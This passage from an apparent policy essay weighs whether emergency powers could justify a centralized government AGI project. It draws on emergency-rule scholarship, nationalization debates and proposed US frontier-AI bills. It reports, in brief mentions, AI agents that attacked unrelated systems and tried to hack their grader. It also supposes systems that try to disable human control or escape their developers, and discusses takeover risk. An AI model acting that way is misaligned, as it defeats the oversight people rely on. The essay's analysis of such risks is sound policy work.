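Tabarrok also argues, more damagingly for the planner, that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, since states and empires have come closest to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed almost a fifth of Cambodia's people. A world government would have to crush dissent to stay in power. It would also want nuclear weapons to deter rebels and a powerful AI to interpret recordings of everyone on earth, so it would have strong reasons to develop the technologies it was supposed to control. He adds that a government with the power to solve a problem may not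 solve it. Many states, for example, could tax pollution but subsidize it instead.

Huemer is more sympathetic to modest international policing of a few especially dangerous technologies, including AI. For AGI, this may be enough for now. His argument is about a world in which anyone can build a doomsday device at home, whereas training the most advanced AI systems still takes enormous data centres that only a few companies and governments can afford. A state can monitor those data centres without monitoring 8 billion people. If training became cheap enough, Huemer's problem would return, and a single project would not solve it without mass surveillance as well.

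### Whether a slow danger can be an emergency

Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, object that arguments like Mittiga's confuse a crisis with an emergency. Anyone can call something a crisis, but an emergency in the political sense exists only once the proper authority has declared it under the law. They compare this to the difference between a declaration of love and a marriage contract. Emergency powers also require an urgent, sudden and temporary danger that makes ordinary lawmaking impossible or unsuitable. They accept that climate change is urgent but argue that "[t]here is time to make laws."

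Lazar and Wallace suspect that supporters of emergency rule really believe that democracies *will not* act on the climate, not that they *cannot*. If so, the purpose of emergency powers is to overrule voters. Lazar and Wallace cite Germany's Weimar Republic, whose leaders repeatedly used emergency decrees to get around political deadlock. Rule by decree came to seem normal, which made it easier for Hitler to replace constitutional protections with emergency powers in 1933.

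Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies with a case in which scientists discover an asteroid that will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century and may well wipe out most life. People can prevent this, but only if many countries take sweeping measures at once and keep them up for decades. Mittiga thinks this is plainly an emergency and could justify special legal powers, even though the danger is not sudden and the measures are not temporary.

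The asteroid example shows that a distant danger can require immediate action. It is a weaker defence of bypassing legislatures, because a parliament with decades to spare can pass an asteroid law this month and amend it every year. The example helps Mittiga only if the parliament refuses to act. Many people would then want somebody to deflect the asteroid anyway, and Lazar and Wallace's rule would seem too rigid. But these people would want it because the evidence was overwhelming and the measures, such as building rockets, did not threaten to leave anyone in charge of the world.

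Mittiga also asks who the proper authorities are. Eighteen national governments and the European Union have declared climate emergencies, so a definition based on official declarations seems to count against Lazar and Wallace, though they regard such declarations as largely symbolic, with no legal force. Mittiga adds that polluting industries have captured many governments, and a critic of AI companies could say much the same about technology policy. However, his preferred remedy is to give legal authority to citizens' assemblies, ideally chosen by lot, and to win this through protest. That would take power from captured officials without giving it to experts. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace deny that they endorse existing institutions as they are, and call flexibility one of democracy's main strengths.

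AI fits their definition better than climate change does in one respect, because a disaster could come within months or even weeks of a clear warning if AI systems began to accelerate their own progress. A legislature might not be able to respond in time. AI fits worse in another respect, because the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI would remain after the first crisis, so a project meant to prevent anyone else from using it would have no natural end.

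### Who decides how much risk is too much

Mittiga's argument puts safety ahead of acceptability. In a review of Mittiga's 2024 book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, the philosopher Matthias Brinkmann (2025) doubts that the two can be neatly separated. Every society lives with some crime and unrest, and a government that tried to eliminate them completely would be unbearable, so citizens have to decide how much of each they can accept. Brinkmann thinks that citizens must also decide how much climate risk is too much and how to weigh it against other values, and that these are therefore questions of contingent legitimacy.

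If he is right, the planner cannot use the emergency to avoid asking the public. Before anyone can say that safety takes priority, someone has to decide that a 20 percent risk of takeover is unsafe enough to suspend the normal rules, and that a 12 percent risk of autocracy is safe enough to accept. The planner was not authorized to make those judgments in the first place.

Mittiga could answer that some dangers are beyond dispute. No reasonable citizen thinks an asteroid on course to hit the Earth is an acceptable risk, so no vote is needed to settle the question. Brinkmann agrees that normal morality gives way in the horrific conditions Mittiga describes, where people can survive only by denying others what they need to survive. He compares this to a doctor telling a patient that she will die soon and horribly unless she changes how she lives, in which case she should obviously change. But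 if the doctor warns only of a worse quality of life, the patient may reasonably decide that some risks are worth taking.

The planner's warning falls between the two. An AI takeover could be as bad as the asteroid, but the planner thinks it will probably not happen, and informed people put the probability anywhere from almost zero to almost certain. The case for treating AI as an indisputable emergency would be much stronger if, for example, several independent laboratories caught advanced systems trying to disable human control and could not stop them. Such evidence would also make it easier for a government to win a vote.

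Brinkmann also objects that Mittiga's definition seems to make Bangladesh's government illegitimate if it wants to protect its people from climate change but lacks the power to do so. If one country built an AGI that the others could not resist, the same definition would also seem to make nearly every government in the world illegitimate. Brinkmann finds it unclear what Mittiga's approach implies about how states should treat one another, so it offers little guidance on whether one state may impose its emergency measures on the rest.

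### Mittiga's conditions applied to a centralized project

Necessity is the hardest condition for a centralized project to meet, because the planner has to show both that lesser measures, such as gatekeeping regulation, would fail and that the government has to create the project without authorization. An emergency might require quick action, but setting up the project would take months, which would leave time to ask a legislature. The same problem arises with Nozick's conditions for skipping prior agreement.

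Lazar and Wallace add that no single state could call authoritarian climate policy necessary unless all states, or at least the key ones, did the same, because one country cannot stop global warming alone. An American AI project would face a similar problem as long as Chinese developers carried on. The planner could seek an agreement with China first, but the negotiations would leave still more time for public debate. In a separate article, Lazar argues that the case for authoritarianism in Mittiga's book fails every step of a proper necessity test, and that apocalyptic language distracts readers from checking whether it passes.

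The project does better on success, since in the planner's example it halves the risk of takeover from 20 percent to 10. By the standards of most emergency measures, that is a reasonable chance of success. But for Mittiga, success means overcoming the crisis, and a 10 percent risk would remain. If a 20 percent risk was an emergency, a 10 percent risk probably is too, so the government could go on claiming emergency powers indefinitely.

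The planner's figure might also be optimistic. Lazar and Wallace observe that when power is concentrated, bad news tends not to reach leaders. Chinese officials, for example, have switched off air-pollution monitors when the readings rose. Engineers on an AI project that answered only to its own board might have similar reasons to play down a failed safety test.

Proportionality requires a government to use emergency powers only in areas relevant to the crisis. Because an AGI could do nearly all kinds of work, the project would create far more power than it needed for its stated purpose. Its founders could reduce the excess by forbidding the project to deploy its systems outside research. A temporary halt to the most dangerous development would meet the requirement much better, because it would create no new AGI for anyone to misuse.

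### When autocracy is also a threat to safety

People might accept a loss of freedom under autocracy in return for safety, but autocrats also kill people. Thomas Hobbes, whom Mittiga treats as the classic source for putting safety first, admitted that unlimited power might have evil consequences but thought that a war of everyone against everyone would be much worse. Mittiga does not go as far as Hobbes, insisting that a legitimate government must not be the source of the danger it claims to be fighting.

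Mittiga's example is Chile in 2019, where the government sent militarized police against mostly peaceful student protests over metro fares. This set off much larger demonstrations, and the government then declared martial law to restore order. Mittiga considers these measures illegitimate because the government had caused most of the danger and had peaceful ways to end it. A government that funded a race toward AGI and then cited the race as a reason for taking sole control would be open to the same objection.

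Once autocracy counts as a threat to safety, foundational legitimacy is at stake on both sides, and the rule that safety comes first no longer settles the matter. The planner can still try to win on safety alone. Suppose that one in four entrenched autocracies would endanger its citizens' lives on a large scale. The total risk to life is then

without the project: 20 + 1/4 × 5 = 21.25 percent

with the project: 10 + 1/4 × 12 = 13 percent

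so the project makes people considerably safer. If every entrenched autocracy were that dangerous, the project would still reduce the total, but only from 25 to 22 percent.

However, the first calculation leaves out the three in four autocracies that would keep their subjects alive but unfree. The probability of such an autocracy rises from 3.75 to 9 percent. If safety always came first, a government could justify making a bloodless tyranny almost certain to reduce the risk to life by one percentage point. Mittiga can avoid this result by appealing to proportionality, but then somebody has to weigh freedom against safety, and Brinkmann's point about who should do so applies again.

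Mittiga's own definition gives another reason for caution. He includes a government's ability to protect its citizens in the future in foundational legitimacy, and says a government must at least not be actively undermining that ability. If an AI project became strong enough to ignore the legislature, the elected government could no longer protect anyone from it, even if the project's leaders were kind.

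Emergency powers also have to end. *Return to Status Quo Ante*, an article on pandemic measures, argues that only the normal political process can produce legitimate decisions, so an emergency response has to leave people able to return to it. However often governments give such powers back in practice, an entrenched autocracy could not be temporary even in principle.

Emergency ethics supports a narrower power much more firmly. Suppose officials learn that a company is about to release a system that has tried to escape its developers' control. The executive orders the company to stop, publishes its reasons and asks the legislature to confirm or cancel the order within two weeks. Locke would recognize this as prerogative, and the order could meet all three of Mittiga's conditions. It also follows the sequence Lazar and Wallace consider proper in a democracy, in which the government acts first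 and the other branches then review its action.

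## Whether leaving AI to private companies imposes the risk too

An emergency order can stop one release, but the company will go on building its next system, and so will its rivals. Defenders of centralization therefore say that critics compare the project with a safe alternative that does not exist. In the planner's example, companies left to themselves expose everyone to a 20 percent risk of AI takeover. Nobody authorized that risk, and a government that could end it has chosen to let it continue. On this view, people will face a grave danger they never accepted whatever the government does, so it should choose the policy with the lowest total risk.

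Much of this is true. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But the defenders' conclusion doesn't follow if imposing a risk is worse than failing to prevent one, or if a government needs a kind of permission that a company does not.

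### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

The philosopher Philippa Foot described two rescues. In one, rescuers driving to save five people from drowning leave a sixth person elsewhere to die because they cannot reach both places in time. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over and killing someone trapped on the road. Most people approve of the first rescue and condemn the second, although in both, five people are saved and one dies.

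A government that leaves AI companies alone fails to prevent a risk that other people create. If it centralizes AI development, it adds 7 percentage points to the risk of autocracy. It also builds the AGI itself, so it imposes the remaining 10 percent risk of takeover too. The planner's table does not show this change from allowing a risk to imposing one. Anyone who thinks that imposing a risk is worse will find the project harder to justify than the fall from 25 to 22 percent suggests.

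Defenders can reply that a government also makes a policy choice when it leaves AI to private companies. In a 2005 article on capital punishment, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments, because they are always choosing among policies for regulating what private people do. American officials also share responsibility for any dangerous model they approve, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) observe in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

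This is a good reason to hold governments responsible for the risk of takeover, but not a reason to choose any particular way of reducing it. A city that lets a factory poison its river shares the blame, but it can fix the problem by making the factory stop, without taking over every factory on the river.

### Private acts and acts in the public's name

A company that races toward AGI may wrong people by exposing them to risk without their consent, but it does not claim that they have a duty to obey it. A government that creates a centralized project orders other developers to stop and makes taxpayers fund the work. It also acts in the name of all its citizens, including those who voted against it. So it has more to justify than a company does, even if the two create equal risks.

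American constitutional law draws a similar line. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that county officials had not violated a boy's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his violent father, although they had received repeated reports of abuse. The case would have been different if a county employee had beaten him. Many people find the ruling harsh, which suggests that the line captures only part of what a government owes its citizens.

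Governments also compare favourably because they can obtain authorization through elections and legislation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares 2024 essays by Amodei and Altman about the future that AI would bring. Both essays present AGI as historically inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable. Barkett argues that the companies thereby claim authority over the future without the democratic accountability that states have. The analysis covers only two essays and does not measure whether readers accepted the claim.

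However, a government does not gain authority just because companies lack it. Someone who takes a stolen bicycle from a thief doesn't become its owner, though she may take it to give it back. Similarly, the companies' lack of authority helps to justify stopping them, but a government that wants to build the same technology and keep sole control of it needs a further argument.

### What developers say about their right to proceed

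Amodei comes fairly close to addressing the question directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he recalls facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company could make the world safer than it would be without that company, partly by getting rivals to copy its safety practices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

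This is a justification in Simmons's sense, and it leaves Anthropic to judge whether the condition for stopping has been met. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would allow more time for public deliberation. But having a say in how AI is used does not include deciding whether companies may build it.

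Some critics also doubt the justification. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to stay in front encourages other companies to race, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who build something terrible to prevent something worse may be mistaken about the world or corrupt in their own thinking. He wants them to follow principles that limit the damage if they are wrong. His warning applies equally to a planner who wants the government to build AGI before a careless company does.

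OpenAI's leaders have also asked for limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Both warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. None of these executives says that the public has authorized them to go ahead.

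### The dispute over nationalization

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" and says that the people must win. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and pay the AI companies' owners nothing. Much of his evidence comes from insiders such as Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

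Ackerman is right that the public should make a decision this grave, but a president who seized the companies by decree would be making it for them. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Ackerman himself complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, and nationalization could easily bring the two closer.

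Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns companies outright, and "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held preliminary talks about acquiring shares. Thierer argues that under government ownership, officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed, rather than letting firms compete to find out what works. He prefers taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

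A planner who fears takeover may regard slower innovation as an advantage. Thierer's worry about officials controlling an information technology is harder to answer, because it does not depend on wanting AI to arrive quickly. The softer forms of nationalization would do little for safety by themselves. Five competing companies could go on racing even if the government owned half of each.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

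*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask for nationalization. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. A rule that binds every developer could solve that problem without putting them all under one owner.

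Amodei's November essay proposes such rules for the United States. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggests giving the government the power to block training or releases.

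Anthropic has taken smaller steps by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This helps explain why he wants a law. A company 90 days ahead of its nearest rival would lose its whole lead by waiting 90 days alone, but would keep it if every company waited. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

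David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large developers can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups can't. He says it "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models". If he is right, regulation would itself concentrate AI in fewer hands. A law limited to frontier developers, of which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five, would spare most start-ups these costs. But it would also miss small models that anyone can download and modify, which worry many safety advocates.

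Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks Amodei's ideas suit Anthropic, but wants the government to do more. The September essay had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf responds that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Without that backing, he argues, an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The November proposal partly answers this criticism by making evaluators a legal requirement, but their pay and independence would still matter.

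Ackerman attacks a draft bill, which Anthropic supports, because it would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. He treats this threshold as permission for smaller disasters. That goes too far, at least as a description of Amodei's position in November. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they complied with every AI law.

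### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state could block | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards | Any advanced model that has not received approval for release | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
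| Who would check the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What stays decentralized | Ownership, research and testing | Ownership, research and testing | Ownership, and research within limits on its pace |
| Status on December 4, 2026 | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

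The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address takeover risk. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Christiano's warning of a takeover risk within six to twelve months was right, those measures would come too late.

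Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would also give the executive branch the most power. A president could press the Commerce Secretary, whom presidents can dismiss at will, to block a company that had offended the White House. The other two bills would spread testing among outside organizations. These would be harder for a president to control, but easier for companies to capture if the companies chose and paid them. Under all three bills, however, several companies would keep their own models and researchers, so a president would not gain sole control of an AGI.

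None of the three is law. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the original FRONTIER Act in July with sponsors from both parties. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that this version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

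Meanwhile, the government relies on less formal pressure. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and a White House body called the SI Force has told them to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

### How well regulation would have to work

Gatekeeping regulation can be the better choice even if it reduces the risk of takeover less than the project does, because it should add less to the risk of autocracy. Suppose regulation raises the risk of autocracy from 5 to 6 percent, while the project raises it to 12 percent. The table shows how far regulation would then have to reduce the 20 percent risk of takeover to be the better choice, depending on how bad someone thinks autocracy is.

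| Autocracy compared with takeover | Weighted risk with the project | Regulation is better if takeover risk falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 | 16 − 0.5 × 6 = 13% |
| Equally bad | 10 + 12 = 22 | 22 − 6 = 16% |
| 1.5 times as bad | 10 + 1.5 × 12 = 28 | 28 − 1.5 × 6 = 19% |

For someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad, regulation needs to achieve only a little over 4 points of the project's 10-point reduction. For someone who fears takeover twice as much as autocracy, it needs to achieve more than 7. These figures are hypothetical, like the rest of the planner's example, but they illustrate the standard for a claim of necessity, such as the one Mittiga's first condition requires. The planner must show that regulation would fall short of the relevant threshold, not just that it would be imperfect.

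The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement to test models before release is effective only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. A shortage of competent testers would be one sign that the requirement was failing. If officials began approving models they had not had time to examine, the law would offer little protection.

Regulation could also fail by acting too late. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A model can cause harm without being on sale. Amodei's September essay describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its work. If evaluators with full access to companies'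 internal systems repeatedly missed behaviour like this, that would be serious evidence that regulation was not working.

But such a failure would not necessarily support a centralized project. If nobody can reliably tell an aligned system from a misaligned one, the project's engineers can't either, and halting development makes more sense than moving it to a government laboratory. A race with China could undermine both American regulation and an American project. The planner needs evidence of failures that a merger would fix. For example, Hadshar and Davidson would change their minds if companies kept racing despite strict enforcement, or if only a single project could keep model weights secure. The United States has not yet enforced binding limits on frontier developers, so nobody knows whether such limits would fail in these ways.

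## Whether emergency powers are given back

If regulation failed and a government took emergency control of AI development, it would probably promise to give that control back. The moral case for emergency rule depends on this promise. Governments have often kept such promises, but democracies are more likely to decline during states of emergency than at other times. It is unclear how much of that decline the emergency powers cause.

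### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and suspends some of citizens' rights. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The study used ratings of countries' institutions by more than 3,000 experts, which show 54 cases of a democracy eroding substantially or breaking down over about forty years (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019).

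The 75 percent is a relative increase in the chance of a fairly rare event. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, its chance in an emergency year would be 3.5 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. Of the declines that did coincide with a state of emergency, 86 percent ended in the collapse of democracy, though that means little without the same figure for declines that began in normal times.

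The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but estimated the increase at 59 percent.

A bigger problem is that governments declare emergencies after something has gone wrong. The researchers adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality, but a riot or a coup attempt can damage a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency. A president who already plans to weaken the courts also has a motive to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney themselves compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse.

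In Turkey, emergency powers sped up a democratic decline that had already begun, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the earlier decline. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan's government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how his party had tightened its control over the media and the judiciary before the coup attempt.

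*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorist attacks might weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics hostile to democratic competition. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If so, a country that refuses to declare an emergency after an attack could still lose much of its democracy.

Counting declarations can also make emergency powers look safer than they are, because governments can get similar powers without declaring anything. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees and India's government locked down the country by decree without involving parliament. Neither declared a state of emergency, so a study of declarations would put both in the comparison group.

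The type of crisis also seems to matter. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, but not with those declared after natural disasters. This fits the idea that political conflict causes much of the decline, though leaders may also find emergency powers easier to abuse during riots than during floods.

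### What emergency constitutions do

About nine in ten national constitutions contain rules for emergencies. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score these rules on an index from 0 to 1. The index measures both how easily a government can declare an emergency and what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media.

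Natural disasters are a fairly clean test of these powers, because no government can cause an earthquake as a pretext. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, accounting for how many people each disaster affected. They report that the more powers a constitution offered the executive, the more people died. They infer that executives use the extra powers for their own advantage rather than to save lives.

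That inference goes further than the evidence. The pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. Countries whose constitutions give rulers more power may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons. Still, the study doesn't support the common assumption that a government needs sweeping powers to protect people.

Governments also break the rules they have. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. The paper found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions, and that unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

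During the pandemic, the difference between regimes reversed. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. This may be because these countries have stricter rules to break and more courts willing to rule that the government broke them. Even so, a planner cannot assume that a well-run democracy will stay within the law in a crisis.

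### What became of COVID-19 powers

About half the world's governments, 99 in all, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 by 10 May 2020. V-Dem's early-pandemic policy brief *Pandemic Backsliding* put 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline and warned that leaders often keep emergency provisions after the situation improves.

Almost every country faced the same virus at the same time, so researchers could compare governments' choices more directly than usual. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if their constitution gave them more power for doing so. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their estimates show that governments were also more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose. Concern for public health and the appeal of power probably both played a part.

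Bjørnskov and Voigt also looked for abuse by counting 132 incidents in which governments arrested journalists, prevented them from reporting or otherwise restricted the media. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to do these things than governments that had not. Other scholars found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained national leaders in many countries. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that the dozens of lawsuits also show how often leaders overstepped their powers.

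All fifty US governors used sweeping emergency measures during the COVID pandemic, and most of these powers later lapsed. *Most States Have Ended Their COVID Health Emergencies* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2022) reports that declarations had expired in close to 35 states by May 2022 and that most of the rest were due to end by August. Governors in at least seven states ended their emergencies and later reinstated them.

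Many legislatures then went further and took away emergency powers that governors had held before the pandemic. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection that is open to constitutional challenge. Whether or not Schwab is right, the legislatures' response is strong evidence against the view that power always accumulates in the executive after a crisis. It also suggests a risk for supporters of emergency action on AI, because a government that overuses such powers once may not have them the next time.

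Laws passed during an emergency can remain in force after it ends, so the expiry of an emergency declaration does not prove that everything has returned to normal. *The Pandemic and Constitutionalism* (2022) described it as still uncertain whether the expanded powers would lead to long-term restrictions on democratic rights.

### Michigan and Hungary

Michigan's legislature declined in spring 2020 to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's emergency declarations, but she kept the emergency going on her own authority. On 5 October the state's supreme court ruled that she had no power to do so, and the emergency ended, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). Wisconsin's supreme court ended that state's emergency in March 2021, by four votes to three.

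Hungary took a different course. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" on 11 March 2020. On 30 March parliament extended it indefinitely and let the government rule by decree. The same law set a prison term of up to five years for spreading false or distorted information that might obstruct the government's measures. The government lifted the state of danger in June, but as *COVID-19 and shrinking civic spaces* explains, a version of this offence stayed in the criminal code. Other changes let the government respond to future health crises without parliamentary approval, including by restricting movement and assembly.

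The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of sometimes overlapping emergencies in Hungary from 2015 onward, over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The government often used its emergency powers for purposes unrelated to the crisis, and it repeatedly amended the constitution to widen those powers.

Michigan's declarations needed the legislature's approval to continue, the legislature was willing to refuse the governor, and the state supreme court ruled against her. Hungary's declarations had no end date, parliament gave Prime Minister Orbán what he asked for, and his government had spent years bringing the judiciary under its control. Peltz found the same pattern more widely, with abuse less likely in countries that had an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and suitably designed emergency rules.

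But these safeguards may be signs of a healthy democracy as much as causes of one. Hungary's democracy began to decline in 2010, ten years before the pandemic. Its government could rewrite the constitution, which Michigan's governor could not do, and a government with that power can also remove a time limit. Anyone copying Michigan's safeguards for an AI project therefore has to ask whether the project could become strong enough to remove them.

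### The stomp reflex

In a later version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp give a reason to expect governments to misuse catastrophes. They write that disaster research has shown mass panic to be a myth, while panic among elites is real. Officials nonetheless often justify emergency powers by the need to control a frightened public. Cremer and Kemp call governments' tendency to respond by reasserting their authority and hiding its use from the public the *stomp reflex*.

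One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without criminal prosecution, and its provisions broadly underpin the country's surveillance network. Another example is the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which the government justified by the threat of sudden war. Cremer and Kemp argue that extreme powers are easier to justify when fear is greater, and by that reasoning a threat of human extinction could justify almost anything.

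The argument is a useful warning about motives, but "reflex" makes the response sound more automatic than it is. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on the finding that more people die in disasters where executives have more emergency powers, but the powers may not cause the extra deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt also point out that some governments can overreach while others do too little. They discuss a paper on "executive underreach", whose examples are the American and Brazilian presidents' failures to protect people from COVID-19.

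The claim that officials mistrust the public is more worrying for a centralized project. If officials expected people to panic, they might hide a failed safety test from the legislature and voters, who would need the information to decide whether the emergency should continue.

### How far the record applies to AI

Taken at face value, the historical record is kinder to the planner than critics might expect. Suppose that states of emergency caused the whole 75 percent increase that Lührmann and Rooney found, and that the AI project was no more dangerous than an average emergency. The risk of autocracy would then rise from 5 percent to

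5 × 1.75 = 8.75 percent

which is well below the planner's 12 percent. For someone who thinks takeover and autocracy are equally bad, the project would lower the total risk as long as the risk of autocracy stayed below 15 percent, three times its starting level. Erosion is a broader category than entrenched autocracy, so this is only a rough comparison. But it means that critics cannot rest their case on past emergencies alone, and need a reason to think that AI would make this one worse.

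Their best reason is that every ruler in these studies needed people who could refuse to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-Yeol, declared martial law and told the military to seize the National Assembly. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the failure to swift public mobilization, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. Automated forces that followed Yoon's orders would not have hesitated, even with the same crowds there.

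Turkey's government still needed officials to run the state after its mass dismissals. No government has ever been free of that need, so studies of past emergencies cannot estimate what a government would do if AI made officials unnecessary.

An AI crisis would also resemble the more dangerous kind of emergency in Peltz's study, because people would have caused it and a government could present rival companies, foreign states or critics of the project as part of the threat.

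The opposite view is that no government would keep a large advantage in AI for long. Amodei says the leading American developers are only a few months apart. If leading developers stayed that close, courts, newspapers and opposition parties could soon use systems nearly as good as the government's, for example to search its spending records for signs of illegal orders. The government would still need people to run data centres and repair equipment. On this view, AI would strengthen both the government and those who hold it to account, and the record of past emergencies would remain a reasonable guide.

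This is plausible while several developers compete, but much less plausible under a centralized project. Foreign rivals might still match the project, but a good model in another country would give citizens little protection from their own police. A short advantage can also have lasting effects. Hungary's state of danger lasted about three months in 2020, but legal changes made during it remained in force after it ended.

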